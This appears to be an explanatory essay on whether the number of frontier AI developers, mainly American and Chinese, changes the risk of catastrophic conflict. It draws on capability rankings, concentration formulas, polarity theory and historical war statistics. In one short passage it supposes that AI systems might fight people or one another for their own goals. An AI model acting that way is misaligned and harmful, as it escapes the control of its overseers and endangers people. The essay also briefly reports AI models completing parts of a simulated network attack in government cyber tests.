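# Does the Number of Frontier AI Developers Change the Risk of Catastrophic Conflict?

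## Who counts as a frontier developer, and which conflicts are at issue?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 a few American companies do this, and a larger group of Chinese companies comes close. People disagree about whether the world would be safer with fewer such developers or with more, and their arguments draw on two older debates. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s over whether two great powers keep the peace better than several. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, ask whether an agreement becomes harder to keep as more parties join it. Catastrophic conflict here means the deliberate use of force or sabotage, by states, companies or AI systems, that could kill on the scale of a great-power war or worse.

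There are at least three defensible ways to count frontier AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts companies and finds three at the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese challengers behind them. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, counts countries and finds two. One could also count a single supply chain, because many Chinese developers rent American-designed chips abroad and train on the outputs of American models. Analysts who count several companies will turn to theories of competition and cartels, while those who count two countries will turn to the Cold War. If there is one supply chain, the main question is whether the state at the top of it can cut off everybody else.

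### The count in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published a new version of its nine-test index on October 27. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that as of December 8, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the index, the best score had risen to 65, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47.

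By the strict definition, there are three frontier developers, all American. There are many more plausible contenders. Gul adds xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and several others in China. There are few contenders outside these two countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes France's Mistral in its data, but Mistral's May 2025 model scored about 135 on the group's capability index, compared with about 147 for an OpenAI model from the month before. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that AI may become "multipolar", and points to growing industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. But its argument is mostly about military applications and the spread of good-enough models, and it still puts the United States and China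 firmly ahead in frontier development.

The size of the Chinese developers' lag depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. By Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for similar models through most of 2025. A follow-up dated December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), matched a Chinese model from October with an American one from June, so the lag in hacking ability has roughly held.

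Measured in index points, the gap looks worse for China. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on October 9 that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, a record low. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis changed its index to give 60 percent of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The leader's margin over Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one, a difference due to the index rather than any loss of capability. By Huxiu's figures, the margin then grew to 18 points by December, and that growth is real because the index stayed the same.

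A rival can stay the same number of months behind the leaders while the gap in points widens, because each month of lag represents more points when the leaders improve faster. The top score rose 7 points in six weeks this autumn, and a rival four months behind a leader improving at that rate may have much less capable models. In July the British institute and its American counterpart tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

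### Where to draw the line

On the October scores, counting every developer within five points of the leader gives two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Widening the margin to eight points adds Google, and twelve points adds Moonshot. Counting every developer whose model leads at least one of the nine tests gives five, including Moonshot, whose model came first on a coding test, and Meta, whose model came first on a test of knowledge work. The best rule depends on the concern. Someone worried that a single developer will get far ahead of all the others should count only those at the very top. Someone worried about who could attack a power grid needs a lower threshold, and should probably base it on hacking tests alone.

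Unreleased models make the count even less certain. Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If an American company held its best model back for six months, a Chinese rival seven months behind the published frontier would be thirteen months behind the real one, and neither the rival nor its government could be sure of it. Chinese companies can hold models back too. Governments that base war plans on AI capability are therefore relying on guesses that could be wrong in either direction.

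### Why a plain count misleads

Counting developers gives each one equal weight, regardless of its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Counting these three developers would still put China ahead of the United States, two to one.

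Concentration, which is how unequally the developers share capability, is a different matter from how many of them there are. The effective number puts both into one figure. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

If five developers have shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the squared shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28, and the effective number of developers is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. If each had 20 percent, the squares would add up to 0.20 and the effective number would be 5. The effective number is lower when shares are unequal because squaring gives a developer with four times the share sixteen times the weight in the sum.

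The effective number of developers can be well below the plain count. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to about 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is five times what ByteDance's model team has and over 36 times what DeepSeek has. The computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and DeepSeek is therefore in a ratio of roughly 36 to 36 to 7 to 1, which gives a plain count of four and an effective number of 2.4. Grouping the same chips by country gives an effective number of 1.2, close to the figure for a single country. This is only a rough illustration because it leaves out Google and most of the Chinese companies. If Google had as much computing power as each of the two leaders, the effective number of developers would be 3.4 out of five.

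Very different distributions can have the same effective number. A leader with 70 percent and thirty small developers with 1 percent each have an effective number of about 2.0, as do two equal rivals, but hardly anyone would expect the same politics from both. The leader's share is therefore useful alongside the effective number. The formula also requires a quantity that can sensibly be divided into shares, such as computing power. Test scores are unsuitable because treating the October scores of 58, 57, 50 and 46 as shares gives an effective number of almost exactly 4, as if the four companies were equals.

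No version of the formula captures dependence, which the idea of a single supply chain helps describe. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes Chinese developers' growing use of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies have begun to block it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed insiders, those safeguards are part of the reason Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model. A US rule in force since November 19 also requires licences that restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under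 threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

If much of a follower's strength comes from the leader, the two are not independent in the way theories of rivalry assume. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Instead of asking how far behind Chinese models are today, they would ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The larger the derived part, the more Chinese companies would slow down too. But the dependence is incomplete. Gul points to LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained without any Nvidia hardware and released in June 2026. By the end of that month it was among the top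 three models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A high rank there is weak evidence of frontier capability, but it suggests that Chinese companies can build a competitive model on Chinese chips.

### Four different disasters

The risk covers at least four outcomes, and the number that matters differs for each, though writers on AI competition often treat them as one.

In a war between states, AI may be the cause, the prize or a weapon. Scholars of war count poles, a pole being a state strong enough that no other state can ignore it when planning for war. The number of poles is the polarity of the system: unipolar with one, bipolar with two, tripolar with three, multipolar with several. When Vashistha and Chatham House write of a "bipolar" race or a "multipolar" industry, they borrow these words for something else, namely leadership in a technology. The two can come apart. No war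 planner can ignore Russia's nuclear arsenal, yet Russia has no frontier developer, and OpenAI has no army. (Whether companies behave like states at all is a separate question.)

Sabotage stops short of open war. A state or a company might corrupt a rival's models, disable its data centres or cut their power, so the relevant count of developers includes both. Most such acts would kill few people or none, so only the worst would be catastrophic in themselves, but a smaller one could still start a war. AI also makes some sabotage easier. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models can now complete part of it unaided. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result overstates what these models could do against a well-guarded target.

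AI systems might also fight one another or people, on behalf of their owners or for their own goals. The number of developers is a poor guide to the number of parties in such a conflict, because one company can run many thousands of copies of one model, and it is unclear whether those copies count as one party or thousands.

The last outcome is a race accident, a disaster that happens because developers cut safety to go faster, with no one intending to harm a rival. It could kill as many people as a war, but it is not a conflict. Much of the AI literature on the number of developers, including most mathematical models of an AI race, covers only race accidents, and a finding that more competitors take more risks is not evidence that more competitors start more wars. A merger between two companies might even make an accident less likely and a war more likely, by removing their reason to rush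 but alarming a foreign government enough to attack. The two risks are also connected, because a government might strike a rival's laboratory for fear of an accident there, or mistake an accident for an attack.

### Anarchy, equilibrium and balance

Three ideas run through the older literature. The first is that states have no authority above them. A company cheated by a competitor can go to court, and the court can call on the police, but no world government exists to enforce a treaty between states. Scholars call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, a term that here does not mean disorder. Each state must therefore protect itself, and a prudent one watches what its neighbours can do as well as what they say they intend. The United States and China are in this condition, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not, or not to the same degree, because both are subject to American law.

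Anarchy helps to explain why states may end up with an outcome none of them wants. The tool for analysing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two states each decide whether to race for military AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

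If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, mutual restraint also becomes an equilibrium, because a state whose rival holds back gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by racing. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. A treaty, an inspection or a reputation for keeping promises could then change the outcome. When the reward is 4, promises alone would change nothing, and only a change in the payoffs would help.

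Balance of power is the tendency of states to prevent any one of them from dominating the rest. They can do it by building up their own strength or by joining forces, and the second method depends on how many states there are. If three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the two weaker ones together outweigh the strongest, provided they trust each other enough to act in time. If only the first two exist, the weaker has no comparable ally and must arm itself or give way.

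## Why would two great powers be safer, or more dangerous, than several?

A state with one stronger rival and no comparable ally has to rely on its own arms. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought this made the world safer, a view he set out in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979). *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) argued instead that war should become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers grows. Much of the later literature debates these two positions.

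The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "stability". Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, defines it as the absence of wars and major crises. Deutsch and Singer use a broader definition, in which no state comes to dominate, most states survive, and no large-scale war occurs. Monteiro (2011) points out in *Unrest Assured* that Waltz later admitted his 1964 essay had conflated peace with stability. The distinction matters because a system can last a long time and still be violent. Europe had several great powers for centuries, and they fought each other for much of that time.

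### The case for two

Waltz's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Great powers often stumble into war because they misjudge who will fight, on which side and how hard.
2. When there are only two, each knows which state threatens it, and no third state can tip the balance by changing sides.
3. Each therefore protects itself mainly with its own weapons and industry, which it can control better than an ally's promises.
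4. So two great powers misjudge each other less often than several would, and go to war less often.

The Suez crisis of 1956 illustrates the third step. Britain and France attacked Egypt against American wishes, and the United States put heavy financial pressure on them until they withdrew. It could do this because its survival did not depend on them. In 1914, Germany did not think it could treat Austria-Hungary that way.

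Waltz accepted that a power with a single rival may overreact, because any gain for the rival looks like a loss, even in a place of little value, and nobody else will step in to prevent it. He judged this the lesser evil, since overreaction wastes money and leads to small wars, whereas miscalculation among several powers leads to big ones. The case for two powers depends heavily on that ranking, which would be reversed if a single overreaction ended in nuclear war.

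Mearsheimer reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. With two great powers, there is only one pair between which a great-power war can break out. Imbalances of power are also rarer. Among several powers, two can gang up on a third, or a strong one can bully a weak one. The others could form a coalition to stop this, but Mearsheimer gives several reasons they may not do so in time. Each may try to shift the burden onto the rest, or hope that its rivals will exhaust one another. Some do not realize that they are next. Diplomacy is slow, so an aggressor may strike before the coalition forms. A neutral country may also separate the aggressor from the state that wants to restrain it, making it harder to intervene.

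Mearsheimer's last point concerns resolve, a state's willingness to fight over an issue rather than concede. Two lasting opponents each gradually learn where the other will not give way, and Mearsheimer argues that this certainty helps keep the peace. When friends and enemies keep changing, each new pair of opponents has to learn this again, and may learn it by going too far.

Mearsheimer also thinks that equality among the great powers matters, whatever their number, and that the most important comparison is between the strongest power and its nearest competitor. He expects two powers to stay closer to equal than several would, because the weaker of two has no major ally to rely on and must catch up by building its own strength.

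Mearsheimer concedes that no study offers conclusive evidence on whether two great powers are safer than several, and that the case for two rests mainly on deduction. Europe had several great powers from the beginning of its state system until 1945, so its history contains no earlier two-power period to compare with the Cold War. He attributes the Cold War peace to the presence of only two great powers, their rough equality and their nuclear weapons, and says that nobody can state precisely how much each mattered.

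### Counting the pairs

The point about pairs is easy to put into numbers. Each of $n$ powers can fight $n-1$ others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Two powers make 1 pair, five make 10 and ten make 45. Suppose that each pair has a 1 percent chance of going to war in any year, and that what happens to one pair has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one war in a year is then

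$$1 - 0.99^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

The annual chance of at least one war is then 1 percent for two powers, about 10 percent for five and 36 percent for ten. Over fifty years, it is about 40 percent for two powers and more than 99 percent for five. The 1 percent risk per pair is only an illustration, but any small risk gives much the same pattern. For five powers to be as safe as two, the annual risk per pair would have to fall about tenfold, to 0.1 percent.

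I would not lean on this arithmetic very far, because pairs are not independent.

Alliances link the pairs of powers. If the ten pairs among five powers always fought together or not at all, the yearly chance of any war would fall back to 1 percent, but the war would involve everyone. The average number of pairs at war in a year would be 0.1 with or without these links. For a given risk per pair, tighter links between states therefore replace frequent small wars with rare huge ones, which offers little reassurance about catastrophic conflict.

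A state also doesn't disappear when it stops being a great power. Britain and France still existed after 1945 and could still have fought each other. Mearsheimer argues that lesser states rarely fight because the two dominant powers demand their allegiance and leave them little freedom to act. The low number of pairs that might fight therefore depends on each great power keeping its own bloc in order.

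### The case for several

Deutsch and Singer start from the same formula and draw the opposite lesson. They treat each pair as an opportunity for two states to trade, bargain or make common cause, so more pairs mean more ties. Their argument has one strand about these ties and another about attention:

1. When there are many powers, a state's opponent on one question is often its partner on another, and it hesitates to fight a partner it needs.
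2. A government has a limited amount of attention for foreign affairs, and it must devote some minimum share to a rival before it moves towards war.
3. Each additional power reduces the share that is left for any one rival.
4. So hostility between any two powers is less likely to build up into war, and war becomes rarer and less intense overall.

The conclusion follows only if the risk of war per pair falls faster than the number of pairs rises. Going from two powers to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten, so the risk per pair must fall more than tenfold. Whether divided attention can reduce it that much depends on how the risk is related to the two states' attention. If each of $n$ powers divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival receives a share of $1/(n-1)$, or a quarter when there are five powers. If the risk is proportional to the average attention the two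 states pay each other, it falls fourfold for each pair, which is too little. If war requires both sides to be absorbed in the quarrel, so that the risk is proportional to the product of their shares, it falls sixteenfold, which is more than enough.

| Great powers | Pairs | Yearly chance of war at 1 percent per pair | Fall in risk per pair needed to match two powers | Fall if average attention matters | Fall if both sides' attention must combine |
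|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | none | none | none |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 3-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 10-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 45-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |

The smaller fall in each pair's risk suits wars that one determined attacker can start. Under that rule, five powers are two and a half times as dangerous as two, because five governments together have more attention to give to quarrels. The larger fall is more plausible for wars that grow out of a dispute in which each side answers the other's threats and arms purchases. Even then, the total yearly risk drops only from 1 percent with two powers to about 0.6 percent with five, and it never goes below 0.5 percent however many powers there are.

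Governments do not divide their attention equally. If two of the five powers each spend 90 percent of their attention on the other, and the remaining three divide theirs evenly, the total risk returns to slightly more than 1 percent even under the more favourable rule, so five powers are no safer than two.

Deutsch and Singer's own version, which requires a minimum share of attention for conflict, gives more abrupt results. If the minimum were 20 percent, five powers could all still fight one another, since each would give every other power 25 percent of its attention, but seven could not, since that share would fall to about 17 percent. Without a way to measure the minimum, it is hard to know whether the shares in any real group of states are above or below it.

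A government that pays little attention to a rival may be less likely to plan an attack on it, but it is also more likely to miss a warning or misread a threat, which is the danger that worried Waltz. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued in 1966 that several powers would have more conflicts than two, though less intense ones, and he preferred a system with two leading powers and several others.

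The argument about ties is harder to quantify, and perhaps stronger. It works only while disputes cut across one another. Once states form two fixed camps, an opponent on one question is an opponent on all of them, and a world of five powers may be as hostile as a world of two, and more complicated. In Deutsch and Singer's model, a system of several powers also destroys itself eventually, though more slowly than two tight blocs would. They hoped that the change under way in the 1960s would give the world time to find something better, provided that nuclear weapons did not spread too fast.

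### Dragged into war, or too late to stop it

Several powers can fail to keep the peace in two opposite ways, which Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call chain-ganging and buck-passing. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. In buck-passing, a state leaves others to resist an aggressor, hoping to avoid the burden or to gain when the aggressor and its opponents wear each other down. Waltz had used the First World War to illustrate chain-ganging and the Second to illustrate buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder pointed out that if having several powers explains both, it does not help predict which to expect.

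They argue that the choice depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attack seems easy, an ally might collapse within weeks, so a state must help it immediately and with full force. If defence seems easy, the ally can probably hold out, and waiting seems to involve little risk or sacrifice.

Before 1914 most European leaders expected short, decisive wars. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for a rapid defeat of France before the army turned on Russia, so even a war over a quarrel in eastern Europe would begin with an invasion in the west. France, disappointed by Russia's lukewarm support in a crisis over Morocco in 1911, resolved to do almost anything to tighten the alliance. Some French officials even thought it would be better if a war started in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight. The French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian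 ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". When war broke out, Russia rushed into a badly prepared offensive in East Prussia to draw German troops away from France.

By the 1930s, the British, French and Soviet governments remembered the trenches of the First World War and expected attacks to fail. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would balance each other or fight to exhaustion. Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not be drawn into fighting on other countries' behalf. This let Hitler take his targets one at a time.

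According to Christensen and Snyder, the leaders had the military facts almost exactly backwards both times. Technology favoured the defender in 1914 and was much more favourable to the attacker by the late 1930s. Their explanation fits both cases well, but they built it to do so, so the fit is weaker support than it seems. They consider several rival explanations, including that leaders in the 1930s had concluded that tight alliances cause wars. They found little evidence for that one, but say they did not look very hard.

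Two great powers should avoid both problems. Neither needs its small allies enough to follow them into disaster, and neither can expect a small ally to stop the other great power alone. Christensen and Snyder add that the superpowers did not always behave this way during the Cold War, which they attribute to domestic politics and mistaken beliefs. They think having two powers reduces both problems but does not eliminate them.

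### One rival to beat

Dale Copeland, in *Neorealism and the Myth of Bipolar Stability* (1996), objected that confidence in two great powers staying at peace rested on a single case, the Cold War. In Copeland's own theory, a declining state that expects to be overtaken may prefer to fight now, while it can still win, and the number of other great powers affects whether war looks feasible.

Suppose a declining state has a strength of 5. If its only rival has a strength of 4 and is growing, one victory would remove the threat. If it faces four rivals of strength 4, beating one leaves three others with a combined strength of 12, and the victor is weaker than before. Among several powers, then, only a state far stronger than each of the others has much reason to risk a major war. With only two powers, a state may be tempted to risk one even if it is just equal to its rival, or perhaps slightly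 weaker.

This objection implies that one of the advantages Mearsheimer sees in a two-power system is also a danger. Mearsheimer thinks that the weaker power will work hard to catch up, and that equality will then keep the peace. But the weaker power's rise is the stronger power's relative decline, so Copeland would expect an attack while the weaker power is catching up. Both could be right, because two powers may be in great danger during that period and safe once they are equal. Mearsheimer mentions Athens and Sparta, and Rome and Carthage, as apparent two-power systems that were warlike, but considers the ancient evidence too sketchy to be conclusive.

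Copeland's reasoning also depends on the other powers resisting. If they leave the resistance to one another, as they did in the 1930s, a declining state might hope to defeat them one by one, and four rivals would offer much less protection than their combined strength suggests.

### The trouble with three

Three is the smallest number of powers at which two can combine against another, and the only number at which the victim then has no potential ally, as Mearsheimer notes in a footnote. If there are four equal powers and two attack a third, the fourth can restore the balance by joining the victim. With three equal powers, any two outweigh the one left out, so each has reason to fear that the others will reach an agreement first. Randall Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) applies this idea to the 1930s, counting Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles.

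Still, attackers have to consider what happens after they win. Suppose three powers have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest and weakest defeat the middle one and divide its strength equally. They now have 7 and 5, and the weaker one has no possible ally against its stronger rival. If it foresees this, it should support the middle power instead. Three powers might therefore be fairly safe if each looks two steps ahead, but very unsafe if one is short-sighted or believes it can take most of the spoils.

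### Only one great power

A single great power has no equal to fight, so the formula for pairs gives zero. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Cold War was peaceful and durable. In his view, no state could seriously contend with the United States for leadership, and smaller states had less reason to compete for security among themselves. A coalition against the United States would be hard to organise, and it alarms other major states less than a dominant neighbour would because oceans separate it from them. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this order was American withdrawal from world affairs.

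Monteiro replied that American forces had fought wars in thirteen of the first twenty-two years of this supposedly peaceful order. He rejects the optimistic assumptions that the dominant state will protect the existing order everywhere and that nobody will resist it. The dominant state may leave a region and let local rivals fight. A small state that refuses to go along with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it, so it must defend itself by whatever means it can, which may bring on the war it fears. According to a summary in the Belfer Center's *International Security* (2012), a sole great power risks war whether it defends the existing order, tries to change it or withdraws.

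Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, replied that Monteiro relies too much on the distribution of power and neglects domestic politics in the countries the dominant state is tempted to remake. But Monteiro and Wohlforth disagree largely because they count different wars. Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, and Wohlforth's case does not require small wars to vanish. Catastrophic conflict mostly means very large wars, so the wars Wohlforth counts are more relevant here. The exception is a small state that responds to its isolation by acquiring nuclear weapons. A single power may also not last, and the years in which a second one catches up are dangerous according to Copeland's theory.

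### How power is known and how allies behave

Waltz and Mearsheimer both assume that two rivals can judge each other reasonably well. Waltz (2000) writes that uncertainty about what states can do multiplies as their number grows. He is surely right that more states mean more estimates for a government to make, but a state with a single rival may still badly misjudge that rival's capabilities. If power comes to depend on AI models that companies keep to themselves, or on rankings in which a change of index quadruples the leader's margin, having only one rival to study could be a small advantage.

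Copeland's argument involves a harder judgment, because a declining state must forecast its rival's strength years ahead. A false forecast could cause the same war as a true one. Wohlforth's argument requires the least precision, since it holds as long as the leader is so far ahead that nobody doubts it. Deutsch and Singer's argument hardly requires states to measure power, but it does require their interests to remain mixed and their attention divided.

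Specialists disagree about how many poles there are today. India's World reports that Mearsheimer dates a new multipolar period from 2017, with Russia as the third great power. In a published exchange between Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues and Mearsheimer, Rajesh Rajagopalan counts only the United States and China. He argues that Russia's nuclear weapons did not make it a great power before 2017 and so cannot have done so since. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth think the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar, but a critic disputes this in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023). Leaders who disagree in the same way could act on different theories, one treating a third state as a vital ally while another dismisses it.

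The assumptions about allies conflict more directly. Two powers are safe only if lesser states are obedient or unimportant, while several are safe only if they are free to change partners yet can be relied on to resist an aggressor. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects America's Asian allies to lose much of their room to hedge between Washington and Beijing as the rivalry deepens. That would weaken the ties on which Deutsch and Singer's argument relies, and leave the United States with allies too important to abandon as it abandoned Britain and France over Suez.

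## What does the historical record of wars show?

Surveys of past wars have not settled whether two great powers are safer than several, because their results conflict and they often measure different things. In 1990 Mearsheimer told a critic that this was a question for evidence, and that nobody had yet surveyed history to answer it. Vasquez (1998), in *The Power of Power Politics*, pointed out that political scientists had been publishing such surveys for years and objected that Mearsheimer had overlooked them.

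Most of them draw on the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer, Deutsch's co-author, founded at the University of Michigan. The project lists the wars between states since 1816 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. It also lists the great powers of each period, between four and eight at a time up to 1965, and estimates each one's share of their combined population, industry and armed forces.

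Some researchers count how many wars begin, while others add up nation-months, the months each country spends fighting. A one-year war between two countries adds up to 24 nation-months, and a four-year war among eight countries adds up to 384. The two wars count equally in the first measure, but the larger one counts sixteen times as much in the second.

### What the concentration index measures

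Many of the studies use an index of concentration that Singer and his colleagues introduced in the early 1970s. If there are $n$ great powers with shares $s_1$ to $s_n$ of their total capabilities, the index is

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\left(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2\right) - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}}$$

The effective number uses the same sum of squared shares. Subtracting $1/n$ makes the index 0 when all the powers are equal, and dividing by $1 - 1/n$ makes it 1 when one power has everything.

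With two equal powers, the squared shares add up to 0.5 and $1/n$ is also 0.5, so the index is 0. With five, both figures are 0.2, so the index is again 0. We therefore can't treat a result about this index as a result about the number of powers, which is what Waltz and his critics were arguing about.

| Shares of capability (percent) | Great powers | Effective number | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
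| 50, 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 66, 34 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 40, 30, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.32 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 45, 45, 4, 3, 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.51 |

The index is also nearly the same whether one state holds 60 percent or two states hold 45 percent each. The Correlates of War list counts Britain, France and (from 1950) China as great powers alongside the United States and the Soviet Union, so the Cold War, the best-known two-power system in history, enters the data as five powers with high concentration. If the list had contained only the two superpowers, and they had been equal, the index would have been zero.

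### One index, opposite results

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first major study, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965*, in 1972. They measured concentration every five years and compared it with the nation-months of war that followed. They were testing two old ideas, that equality keeps the peace because nobody can be confident of winning, and that a clear hierarchy keeps the peace because everybody knows who would win. Higher concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century, which fits the first idea, and with less war in the twentieth, which fits the second.

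*The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) found that wars began most often when concentration was moderate, and less often when it was low or high. This upside-down U could produce the same reversal between the centuries without any real change in politics around 1900, though politics may also have changed. If most nineteenth-century readings lay on the rising side of the curve and most twentieth-century readings on the falling side, straight lines fitted to each century would slope in opposite directions. Mansfield also separated concentration into the number of great powers and the inequality among them, which is necessary for studying the effect of the number.

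Vasquez found that the peak in Mansfield's curve depends heavily on one period. Eleven wars began between 1845 and 1869, and at least eight were part of the unification of Italy and Germany. If those eight are counted as two larger wars, much as the many campaigns against Napoleon are usually counted as one, the period has only five wars. The average gap between wars then rises from a little over two years to five, and much of the peak disappears.

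Both ends of the curve have problems too. The years of low concentration and few wars include 1914, when the one war that began was the First World War, so a count of wars doesn't measure their severity. The years of high concentration and few wars are 1920–24 and 1946–64. Both periods followed a world war that had ruined the losers, which raised concentration, and had left much of the world too exhausted to fight again. Exhaustion could explain the small number of wars just as well as concentration does.

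Chance may also play a part. Readings at five-year intervals give only about fifteen per century. If concentration had no effect on war, the correlation between fifteen readings of each would typically be about 0.27 above or below zero, and would exceed 0.5 in either direction about one time in twenty. Power also shifts slowly, so each reading resembles the last, and fifteen readings contain less information than fifteen unrelated cases would. Moderate correlations with opposite signs in two centuries are therefore weak evidence of a real reversal.

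In *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, Ray and Bentley (2010) judged that results were still inconsistent after almost four decades of research with the index, and that many of the theories connecting concentration to war were implausible or illogical. They did not think flaws in the index explained these problems, and they called for better reasons for choosing which variables to study.

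One such variable may be how far the great powers cooperate. The political scientist Konstantinos Travlos devised a scale that adds a point if nearly all the great powers take part in congresses or organisations that deal with security, adds another if nearly all share an alliance that targets none of them, and subtracts 1.5 points if some of them ally against another. The score is highest for 1816 to 1822, just after the Congress of Vienna, and lowest for 1950 to 1970, the main Cold War years. From 1816 to 2007, conditions were most peaceful when the great powers cooperated in this way and power was concentrated. But low cooperation doesn't always lead to a world war, since none broke out between 1950 and 1970.

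### More wars or larger ones?

The results look more consistent when the frequency and size of wars are considered separately. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, called a period bipolar if the two strongest great powers held more than half of all great-power capabilities. The system was multipolar for 34 percent of the time between 1815 and 1965, and 27 percent of the wars involving great powers began in those multipolar periods. Wars were therefore slightly less frequent in multipolar periods, but chance could easily explain the difference. The difference in size was much greater, as three-quarters of the wars in multipolar periods were large, measured in nation-months, while about three-quarters of those in bipolar periods were small.

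In a chapter of a 1985 volume edited by Sabrosky, Jack Levy reported something similar over five centuries. He used historians' consensus to decide how many great powers there were. According to Vasquez, wars were more frequent but less severe in Levy's bipolar periods than in his multipolar ones, the reverse of what Rosecrance expected.

If these findings are right, they suggest that catastrophic conflict is less likely in a two-power world. Vasquez uses them against Mearsheimer because they show that such a world is not peaceful. But frequent small wars may be much less dangerous than a rare world war, and Mearsheimer was mainly concerned with war among the strongest states.

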